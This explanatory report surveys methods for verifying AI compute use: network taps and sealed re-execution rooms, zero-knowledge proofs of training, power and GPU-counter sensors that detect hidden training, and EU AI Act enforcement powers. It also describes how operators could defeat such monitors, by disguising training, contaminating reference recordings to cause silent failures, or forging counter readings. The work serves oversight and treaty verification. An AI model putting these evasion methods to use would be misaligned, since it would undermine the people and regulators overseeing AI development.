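A government may not trust snapshots taken by chips that a rival designed or has held for years. Cankaya therefore moves the instruments from the chips to the cables in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The system is designed for an agreement between rival states. It is meant to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya expects totals such as training FLOP to be too coarse to expose covert development, so the system is meant to record enough to identify every pass of data through a model.

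A network tap copies the traffic in a cable. In Cankaya's design, the tap sits where a group of AI servers connects to the outside, and all other routes out are closed. It divides the traffic into blocks, hashes each one and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It does not interpret the traffic, and nobody can reprogram it.

The operator will worry that a foreign device in its data centre might send out more than hashes. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator an exact copy of everything the device sends. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match. The operator's equipment also retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the retransmission is faithful. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of which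 hashes belong to which jobs.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching traffic and a description of the computation that produced it into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with no outside connection: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes, repeats the declared computation and compares the outputs. It then applies the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the job was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list. The room releases a result only if the clusters agree, and the result is normally little more than a pass.

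The verifier needs powerful AI chips to repeat the work quickly, but may not trust those chips either. A much simpler trusted computer can give such a chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. The chip then cannot produce a matching answer without doing the calculation.

Guards, cameras or sensors would monitor who enters the data centre, which machines they touch and how the taps are wired. Other sensors would detect radio or sound signals that could carry results past the taps. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters and other optical parts, the only components both sides have to trust. Cankaya keeps the number of trusted components small because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices.

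Re-execution is useful only if the second calculation gives the same output as the original. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so repeated runs can differ slightly. Cankaya proposes that the operator avoid operations whose order varies unpredictably and record the details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions, the division of work between chips and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software that imitates the original chip's rounding. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as running them, and thought it practical only at very small scales.

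The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a finished model by themselves, and much of the traffic that identifies their work is compact, easily interpreted text. In training, thousands of chips exchange much larger volumes of numbers, so either the guarded perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster or the taps have to sit on much faster internal links. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple optical taps can work at those speeds. In the near term, Cankaya's system may be more useful for confirming that a data centre serves only approved models than for documenting a training run.

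### Deterrence, and faults that look like cheating

None of these systems has to catch every violation. Like Shavit, Cankaya assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can stay hidden, and adopts a condition for deterring one:

**chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million from a forbidden run. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of about $530 million is enough to remove the incentive. If the chance is 26%, the penalty has to exceed $1.9 billion. The verifier has one advantage, which is that a hidden opponent has to defeat every layer of monitoring on every attempt. But the opponent can rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment and attack the real system only when confident of the method.

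The condition also assumes that detected violations are punished. But a check can fail because of deliberate deception, a memory error or a bug in the inspector's software, and the failure alone does not show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the company could pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, the penalty for the rest would have to double.

Accidental failures become common when there are many checks. If one check in a thousand failed by accident, 300 checks on a fully compliant operator would produce at least one failure 26% of the time. Treating every failure as a breach would make the agreement unworkable, but ignoring failures would give cheats an excuse. A verifier could also rig its device to produce false faults, each leaking one bit of data to the outside, so Cankaya recommends an agreed limit on how many faults the operator has to tolerate.

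Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify those steps. Baker and colleagues list some possible steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

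### Six layers, and four things to verify

Baker and colleagues, who examined a wider range of methods, give a verifier two tasks, checking declared uses and detecting undeclared ones. The first means establishing whether the operator described its jobs accurately and whether those jobs complied with the rules. The second means looking for undeclared uses in known data centres and in hidden ones. A cheat will choose whichever of these four parts is weakest, so a scheme's overall chance of success is roughly its chance of success on that part. Even a perfect training transcript settles only the first two parts, and only for the run it describes.

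The study sets out six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts by itself. One relies on security features inside AI chips. The chips would run only approved firmware and sign certificates of the work they had done. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation but requires the most trust in the chip. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

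Two more layers use separate devices. The first is network taps, although a tap that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to cutting-edge equipment that manufacturers often package with the chips. The second re-runs parts of declared jobs and uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to check whether those jobs account for all the electricity and time that the chips used. The totals will never match perfectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of chips that repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might really involve 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could try to hide other work in the difference.

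The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These layers also protect the technical ones, because anyone who designs a hardware flaw or swaps a chip might talk. A small, loyal and closely watched team would be harder to penetrate. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

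Scher and Thiergart favour another method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would confirm that a data centre had divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Serving a text model requires little communication between groups, but a large training run has to share updates across thousands of chips, which the slow connections would hinder. They would also obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and better methods for training over slow connections could make the limits ineffective. The limits might also allow some reinforcement learning, since much of its computing goes into generating answers, although the groups would still need regular copies of the updated model.

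### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary, because nobody would have to look at the operator's secrets. This cryptographic technique lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could prove that a training step followed its declared procedure, and the verifier could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the model or the data.

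The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. For inference, proving only a random sample of requests reduces the burden. Cankaya calculated that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the day's requests had broken the rules. Training requires much more computation, and Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs were impractical for long runs of large models.

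Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that developers can avoid most of the computation by proving only random samples of a run. Before training, the developer uses a Merkle tree to commit to a description of the model, the dataset and the starting weights. The tree combines many hashes into one, so the developer can later reveal a single item without exposing the others. The developer then proves one complete training step on examples that the auditor picks.

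During training, software commits to six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while network taps independently hash the traffic between machines. The auditor can then name any step and choose random entries from its calculations. The developer repeats that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries match the commitments and follow from the declared procedure. If 1% of the entries in one large calculation are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries leaves a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing the error, by the same formula that applies to chips. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, so a developer that had committed to a limit could not produce a valid proof after exceeding it.

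For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2 to 10% of the training cost. Most of it comes from making the GPUs give identical results every time, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2%. The extra cost at larger scales is a projection. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips.

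That estimate covers only part of what frontier developers now do, because the design applies only to pre-training dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, in a single data centre. It does not yet handle mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, both of which are common in recent models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say it could be extended to both without a redesign.

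They also list 13 unsolved problems and consider proving backpropagation (the backward calculation that determines how to change each parameter) the riskiest. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof that follows the GPU's own arithmetic, since they also describe an earlier system that proved a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model in simplified arithmetic. If the problem can't be solved, they would have to rethink the protocol. Even a complete proof would cover only the run that the developer declared, so the verifier would still need to account for the other chips.

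### What each design needs and what already exists

The table groups the designs by the equipment they require. It also includes an add-on processor, discussed by Scher and Thiergart, that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof box and monitor or restrict the chip's work.

| Equipment needed | Design | What researchers or companies have built | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Training transcripts with partial re-running | Proof-of-learning software, which other researchers have fooled | The verifier receives hashes; re-running takes place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust |
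| Existing | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Similar programmes in other fields | Questions stay within an agreed scope |
| Retrofit | Slow connections between groups of chips | The basic networking equipment | Inspectors see the wiring, not the code |
| Retrofit | Network taps and a sealed room | Commercial taps; exact replay of one small model | Data stay in the building; little more than a pass or fail leaves |
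| Retrofit | Add-on processor in a tamper-proof box | Early designs | The processor reports only agreed facts |
| Retrofit and new software | Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Proofs of inference and of single fine-tuning steps | The verifier sees the proof, the number of layers and the model's rough size |
| New or specially equipped chips | Random snapshots of weights | Some of the security features, on some chips | The verifier receives hashes |
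| New chips | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Security features with known weaknesses | The chip signs a certificate without revealing the data |

Several entries in the third column come from other industries. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, partly to meet audit rules, but these taps do not have to withstand a hostile government. Cankaya says the arrangement of mutually distrustful processors still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it, and that nobody has yet built the fixed-function device needed to strip hidden messages from the traffic.

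Security features in chips have come closer to real use. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia and others offer, lets an approved program work on encrypted data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so the pilot is better evidence that the technology would work between a company and its own regulator than between rival states.

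Scher and Thiergart give rough development times, assuming strong political support. They think registries of training transcripts and limits on connections could be ready in less than a year. Partial re-running would take one to five years and add-on processors two to five, although one version of the processor might take less than two. The gap between registries and partial re-running matters because, until inspectors can re-run some of the training, a registry only prevents the developer from changing its account of the training later.

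More access can make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which needs no major research but exposes some of a developer's most valuable secrets. As a middle option, a domestic regulator could require developers to commit to their transcripts from the start of a run, then have its staff watch a developer re-run randomly chosen segments on the developer's own machines. This would lack Shavit's strongest safeguards, since the developer would control the hardware. But a company that wanted to deceive the regulator would have to prepare a false transcript before it knew which segments the regulator would choose, and keep every engineer who helped from reporting it.

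## Laboratory tests of sensors that detect training

Re-running parts of a declared job cannot reveal a job that the operator did not declare. To find an undeclared job, a verifier needs an instrument that recognises training from the outside, without reading any code. Researchers published three laboratory tests of such instruments between June and November 2026. The tests used working GPUs, but never more than eight at once.

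### The rhythm of training

Inference runs data through a model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the parameter changes and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an optimiser update, which applies the changes.

These steps are visible in a chip's power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. In fine-tuning, each forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power, followed by a longer, more uneven backward pass. Power dropped sharply whenever the software paused to save a checkpoint.

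Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimiser update is the part of training that stands out most. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory instead of multiplying them, so the current briefly falls and fluctuates more slowly. Inference has no such step. It alternates between prefill, when the chip processes a whole prompt at once and draws a lot of power, and decode, when it generates the answer one token at a time and draws less.

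High power use alone does not show that a GPU is training a model. Wang and colleagues found that once a GPU reaches its power limit, extra work makes the job take longer but does not raise the power reading. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. An instrument therefore has to track how its readings change over time.

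Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot easily remove this pattern. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, so an operator can change when it uses that energy but cannot avoid using it without training less. This is a good reason to expect that some signal will always remain, but it does not give the verifier a simple test, because the verifier does not know how many tokens the chip processed.

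Power readings are also better evidence of the kind of work than of the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that a power meter alone could not rule out a hidden workload as large as the entire capacity of an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Re-running the declared work reduced the largest hidden workload that could not be ruled out to about 6% of capacity, under the conditions most favourable to the verifier.

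### Three experiments

Rahman and Tajdari used only the counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs. They read nine of them once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

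The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

The program also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly. But a version fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a good range of data-centre hardware, but perhaps not from every model on the market.

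Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip, with a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. They collected 1,610 traces, each a five-second recording at about ten million readings a second. The 930 ordinary traces covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In the other 680, the researchers had disguised the training. A random forest sorted the ordinary traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models not used to fit it. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

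In these first two experiments, detection fell when the researchers disguised the work, in the worst cases to roughly half.

Both programs learned from labelled examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, which Kimpson calls a signature check. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the verifier records what that work looks like, and the monitor flags any difference. The verifier therefore does not have to anticipate how someone might hide a training run.

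Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 and fitted the monitor only to prefill, decode and idle time. The monitor repeatedly splits the recordings at random and scores a five-second window as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to isolate it. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a second set of recordings of permitted work. The window moves forward one second at a time, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

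On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes in the declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median detection delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a breach. An alarm from a classifier fitted to examples of training is more informative. The classifier Kimpson ran for comparison stayed silent during the non-AI work but raised three false alarms in less than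 half an hour of declared inference.

Kimpson also showed that a classifier can perform poorly on recordings from a different setup. He fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces, one using only the ordinary traces and the other also using traces of disguised training. On his own recordings of prefill, the first wrongly flagged 2.4% of windows as training and the second flagged 100%. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this, but a verifier who bought either classifier ready-made could not have known in advance which result to expect.

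### Built-in counters and external probes

Every recent Nvidia GPU has built-in counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the work, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that Rahman and Tajdari cite makes a job take at least 13 times as long. The counter readings do not reveal the model's parameters or its data. However, they pass through software that the operator controls, and a better classifier will not help if the operator forges the readings or replays old ones.

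Rahman and Tajdari say a verifier would need three safeguards before it could trust the counters on an operator's own hardware: a path from the counters to the monitoring program that the operator cannot alter, a signature on each reading made with a key held in the hardware, and proof at start-up that nobody has changed the monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues say that the protected path and the proof of unaltered software do not yet exist.

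A cloud company that monitors its customers is in a better position, because customers control their own programs but not the machines that run them. The company could already use the counters to supplement its billing records. Seferis and Fist's proposal for spotting divided runs requires each provider to recognise training on its own machines, and the first experiment is the best evidence so far that a provider could do this.

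An external probe does not rely on the operator's software, but someone has to enter the data centre, attach the probe and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. A probe can also miss part of what it is supposed to measure. Kimpson's probe was on the GPU's main supply cable, so it did not record the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

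Probes also raise a confidentiality problem, because other researchers have used electrical and magnetic emissions to reconstruct a neural network's design and, in some cases, its parameters. Detecting training may not require such fine measurements. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%. A mandate could therefore cap the sampling rate, although none of the three experiments measured how much confidential information a slower probe would still reveal.

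A regulator could also check the counters with a temporary external meter, though this method would suit a domestic regulator better than a rival state. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a consumer smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that the GPU reported. Individual readings typically differed from this trend by 38 watts, so such a check would expose crude forgery but not a small discrepancy.

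### Loud and silent failures

A signature check can be no more reliable than its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson's reference has two parts, one to train the program to recognize permitted work and one to set the alarm threshold. He damaged each part to see the effect.

In one test, Kimpson left idle time and prefill out of both parts. The monitor's alarm was then on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in that state, but the verifier finds out immediately that it has failed.

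Kimpson next put idle time back into only the recordings used to set the threshold. Because the program had not been trained on idle time, it gave those windows high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Kimpson calls this a silent failure because the verifier would have seen no alarms, just as when a working monitor observes inference. An honest inspector could cause this failure through a clerical mistake.

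An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every hidden run of one kind. Small errors matter this much because some permitted windows score about the same as the rest. With the complete reference, permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and all others scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

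Testers can catch this kind of fault with a positive control, in which they deliberately run known training to check whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such training, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. A control that uses only ordinary training can still miss other faults. The monitor that could no longer detect one kind of hidden run still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed.

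### Rules for commissioning and testing

Kimpson draws several lessons for verifiers, and a mandate could turn them into requirements for putting an instrument into service and keeping it there:

1. Inspectors witness the reference recordings and obtain independent evidence that the operator is not training at the time, for example from network taps or by re-running some of the declared work.
2. The recordings cover several days. In Kimpson's data, a short reference from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% on its own day.
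3. Both parts of the reference contain every workload that the operator has declared, including idle time. If the operator wants to run something new, inspectors record it first.
4. Before relying on the monitor, inspectors test it on fresh recordings of permitted work, which bring out loud failures, and on known training, which brings out silent ones.
5. Some of the known training resembles permitted work as closely as possible.
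6. Inspectors repeat the controls at unannounced times and after any change to the hardware, software or declared workload.

The sixth rule goes beyond Kimpson's evidence, which covers only a few days, but regulators already require regular calibration of smokestack emission monitors. Under any of these rules, a year without an alarm does not show that an instrument works.

The number of control runs needed depends on how much confidence the law requires. If a monitor catches 95% of training runs of a certain kind, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. An inspector who sees it catch all 59 can therefore be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of runs of that kind.

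Running a five-minute control on each of 100,000 GPUs once a month would use about 8,300 GPU-hours, or 0.01% of the cluster's time. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about $17,000 a month. Interrupting customers' service would probably cost the operator more, which is a reason to test only a random sample of chips.

### From one GPU to a hundred thousand

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. If each GPU in a large cluster had its own monitor and the rate stayed the same, the verifier would receive

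**100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour**

or about three every second. If an inspector needed ten minutes to clear each one, more than 1,800 inspectors would have to be at work at any moment.

The true figure could be much lower or much higher. The single alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, and operators of busy data centres try to keep their chips from idling. Kimpson's test day included only 0.475 hours of declared inference, and no alarm occurred in that time. When no alarm occurs in a period *T*, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ *T*, which here is 6.3 alarms an hour. For 100,000 GPUs running inference, the data are consistent with anything from no alarms to about 630,000 an hour.

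By the same formula, a verifier would need 300,000 GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm to show that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce less than one false alarm an hour. The cluster would complete that work in three hours, but the calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem, because it judges every 30-second window separately. If 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs were running hidden training, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 of them in each window and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, so only about one flag in four would be right. The verifier could wait for repeated flags, since a training run lasts for days or weeks. This would filter out random errors, but not repeated errors on a permitted workload that always resembles training.

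Pooling the chips on a server would help more. The verifier would respond only when two GPUs on the same server were in alarm at once. With eight GPUs per server and independent false alarms lasting ten seconds each, this rule would cut the 11,000 false alarms an hour to about 25. Requiring three GPUs would cut them to one about every 42 hours. Large training runs use whole servers, so the rule would only slightly reduce sensitivity to them. But false alarms may well not be independent. A software update on every machine could change the signature of permitted work and set off thousands of alarms at once.

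The verifier could also put one power meter on the whole site. Thousands of GPUs in a training run compute together, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider (2026)*, a paper on power equipment for data centres, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. This synchronised swing grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. The ratio of the swing to those fluctuations should therefore be about 100 times higher with 10,000 chips than with one.

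Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated power readings. Their method searches for a repeating cycle of roughly one second and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When they combined a day of observations, the method raised a false alarm at 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a large training run. At that rate, a real site would have a false alarm about every two years.

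Those figures come from a simulation, not from measurements at a real site. The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of effects on the electricity grid, and Kimpson and colleagues constructed the inference part from published descriptions of how inference systems work. Some harmless loads also have a regular cycle, including servers that only do prefill and the power controller inside a GPU. A verifier would need a catalogue of such sources for each site.

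Existing site equipment may take readings too slowly for this method, which requires at least two a second. The operator described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reads even its critical equipment no more than once every three seconds. The same operator smoothed its power draw to protect the grid and its own equipment, and the pulses from training disappeared. An operator could therefore make a site meter useless for detecting training without trying to hide anything. A mandate that relied on a site meter would have to specify the meter and require operators to disclose any smoothing.

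Electricity companies might be able to detect some training without new instruments. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for substations whose loads rose and fell together, using the once-a-second readings that utilities already collect. They intended the method for grid reliability and tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, but in principle it could also point to a run spread over several sites. The method assumes that the synchronised episodes last 10 to 30 seconds. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a whole cycle takes about a second, and a meter that took one reading a second detected only a third of the training. Measurements from a large run would show which assumption is more realistic.

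### Conditions that remain untested

The table compares the scale of the three laboratory experiments.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs in one run | 8, on one server | 1 | 1 |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 21 billion | 168 million |
| Total recording | About 117 GPU-hours | About 2 hours | 23.4 hours |
| Permitted AI work | 40 inference workloads | Prefill only | Prefill and decode on one model |
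| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia H200 |

A frontier run spans many servers, and the traffic between them could make training easier or harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari expect the traffic to make it easier, because their classifier did very well on servers with several GPUs. None of the three experiments included chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

The mix of work in a real data centre may be a greater difficulty. One site may serve many models to many users, process data and fine-tune small models, all of which the law might permit. A signature check would need a recording of every declared workload, and Kimpson did not test how the size of the reference or the rate of false alarms would grow with the number of workloads. If the operator is allowed to do some training, detecting training is not enough to determine whether a run is lawful, because the verifier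 also has to know the run's size.

There is also no evidence about how the sensors perform over long periods. Kimpson's recordings of decode stayed stable over five days, but his idle recordings differed noticeably from day to day. An instrument in a data centre would have to work through years of software updates, hardware repairs and changes of season. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but as of October 2026 they did not have the hardware.

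## What existing laws make developers record and report

The laws that govern large AI models in the European Union, the United States and China rely on estimates and documents that developers prepare themselves. None requires measuring instruments inside training clusters or provides for routine inspection of training sites. EU officials can, however, demand a model's source code, and since July 2026 they have been able to enter some companies' premises in Europe. An American order, now rescinded, made companies report where their largest clusters were.

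### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

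A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, which they can do because they reserve computing capacity in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for the rest of the model's life. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, because the guidelines treat everything that one developer builds on a pre-training run as the same model.

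The notification can be short, but it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer estimated it. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept the developer's safeguards as a reason to exempt the model.

These duties apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that trained a model only for its own staff could therefore argue that it had no duty to notify, even though outsiders know least about internal use.

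The Act also requires technical documentation. Under Annex XI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must record the compute used in training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. They give these records to the AI Office on request. A developer that does not know its energy consumption may calculate it from the compute. In that case the two figures will always agree, so the energy figure cannot provide the independent check on compute that Erben and colleagues suggested.

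Developers of the most advanced models send other documents to the European Commission without being asked: notifications, reports of serious incidents, safety frameworks and reports on individual models. They submit these through a secure platform called EU SEND. The frameworks and model reports follow a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

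### A margin of 30%

Developers may estimate compute from their hardware records, from the model's design or in some other way. In the developer's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure may be from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The true figure could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold whenever the estimate is above about 0.77 × 10²⁵.

That margin is hard to meet with current methods. The two main counting methods differ by more than 30% on average, and reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate.

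The legal total also differs from the amount of arithmetic the chips perform. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would have left out most of this computing. But developers need not count failed experiments, safety tests, the training of a teacher model used for distillation, or the training of models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

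Developers may also leave out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. A declaration that is accurate under EU law could therefore produce the kind of mismatch that Scher and Thiergart described. An inspector with perfect hardware readings would still have to work out how much of the difference was legitimate.

### Powers to demand, test and enter

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical dialogues with developers and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

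Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A request could presumably cover job records or utilisation figures. But the article does not require developers to create any particular log, so the most useful readings may no longer exist when officials request them after a run.

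The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials test a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that, under a draft of the detailed rules, this access could also include the model's weights and the infrastructure used to host it. This is the closest these provisions come to inspecting computing equipment, but the purpose is to test the model, and the machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it.

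The original Act gave the Commission weaker powers than the EU's other digital laws did. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission could directly carry out inspections or interviews only when acting as a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Article 75a, added by amendments in 2026, lets AI Office staff enter a company's premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*). They can ask the police for help if someone obstructs them, and they need a court's permission where national law requires it. The office can also order a company to retain data.

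Article 75a applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 75* places two main groups of systems under the AI Office, those whose maker also developed the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot from a frontier developer would normally be in the first group, so inspectors might find records about its model while investigating the product. They could inspect only premises in the EU, so they could not visit a training cluster in Texas. The article does not set a schedule of visits.

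Fines for breaches of the rules on models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, a developer risks such a fine if it fails to notify the Commission of a model or ignores a request for information. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### The first requests

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already been sent.

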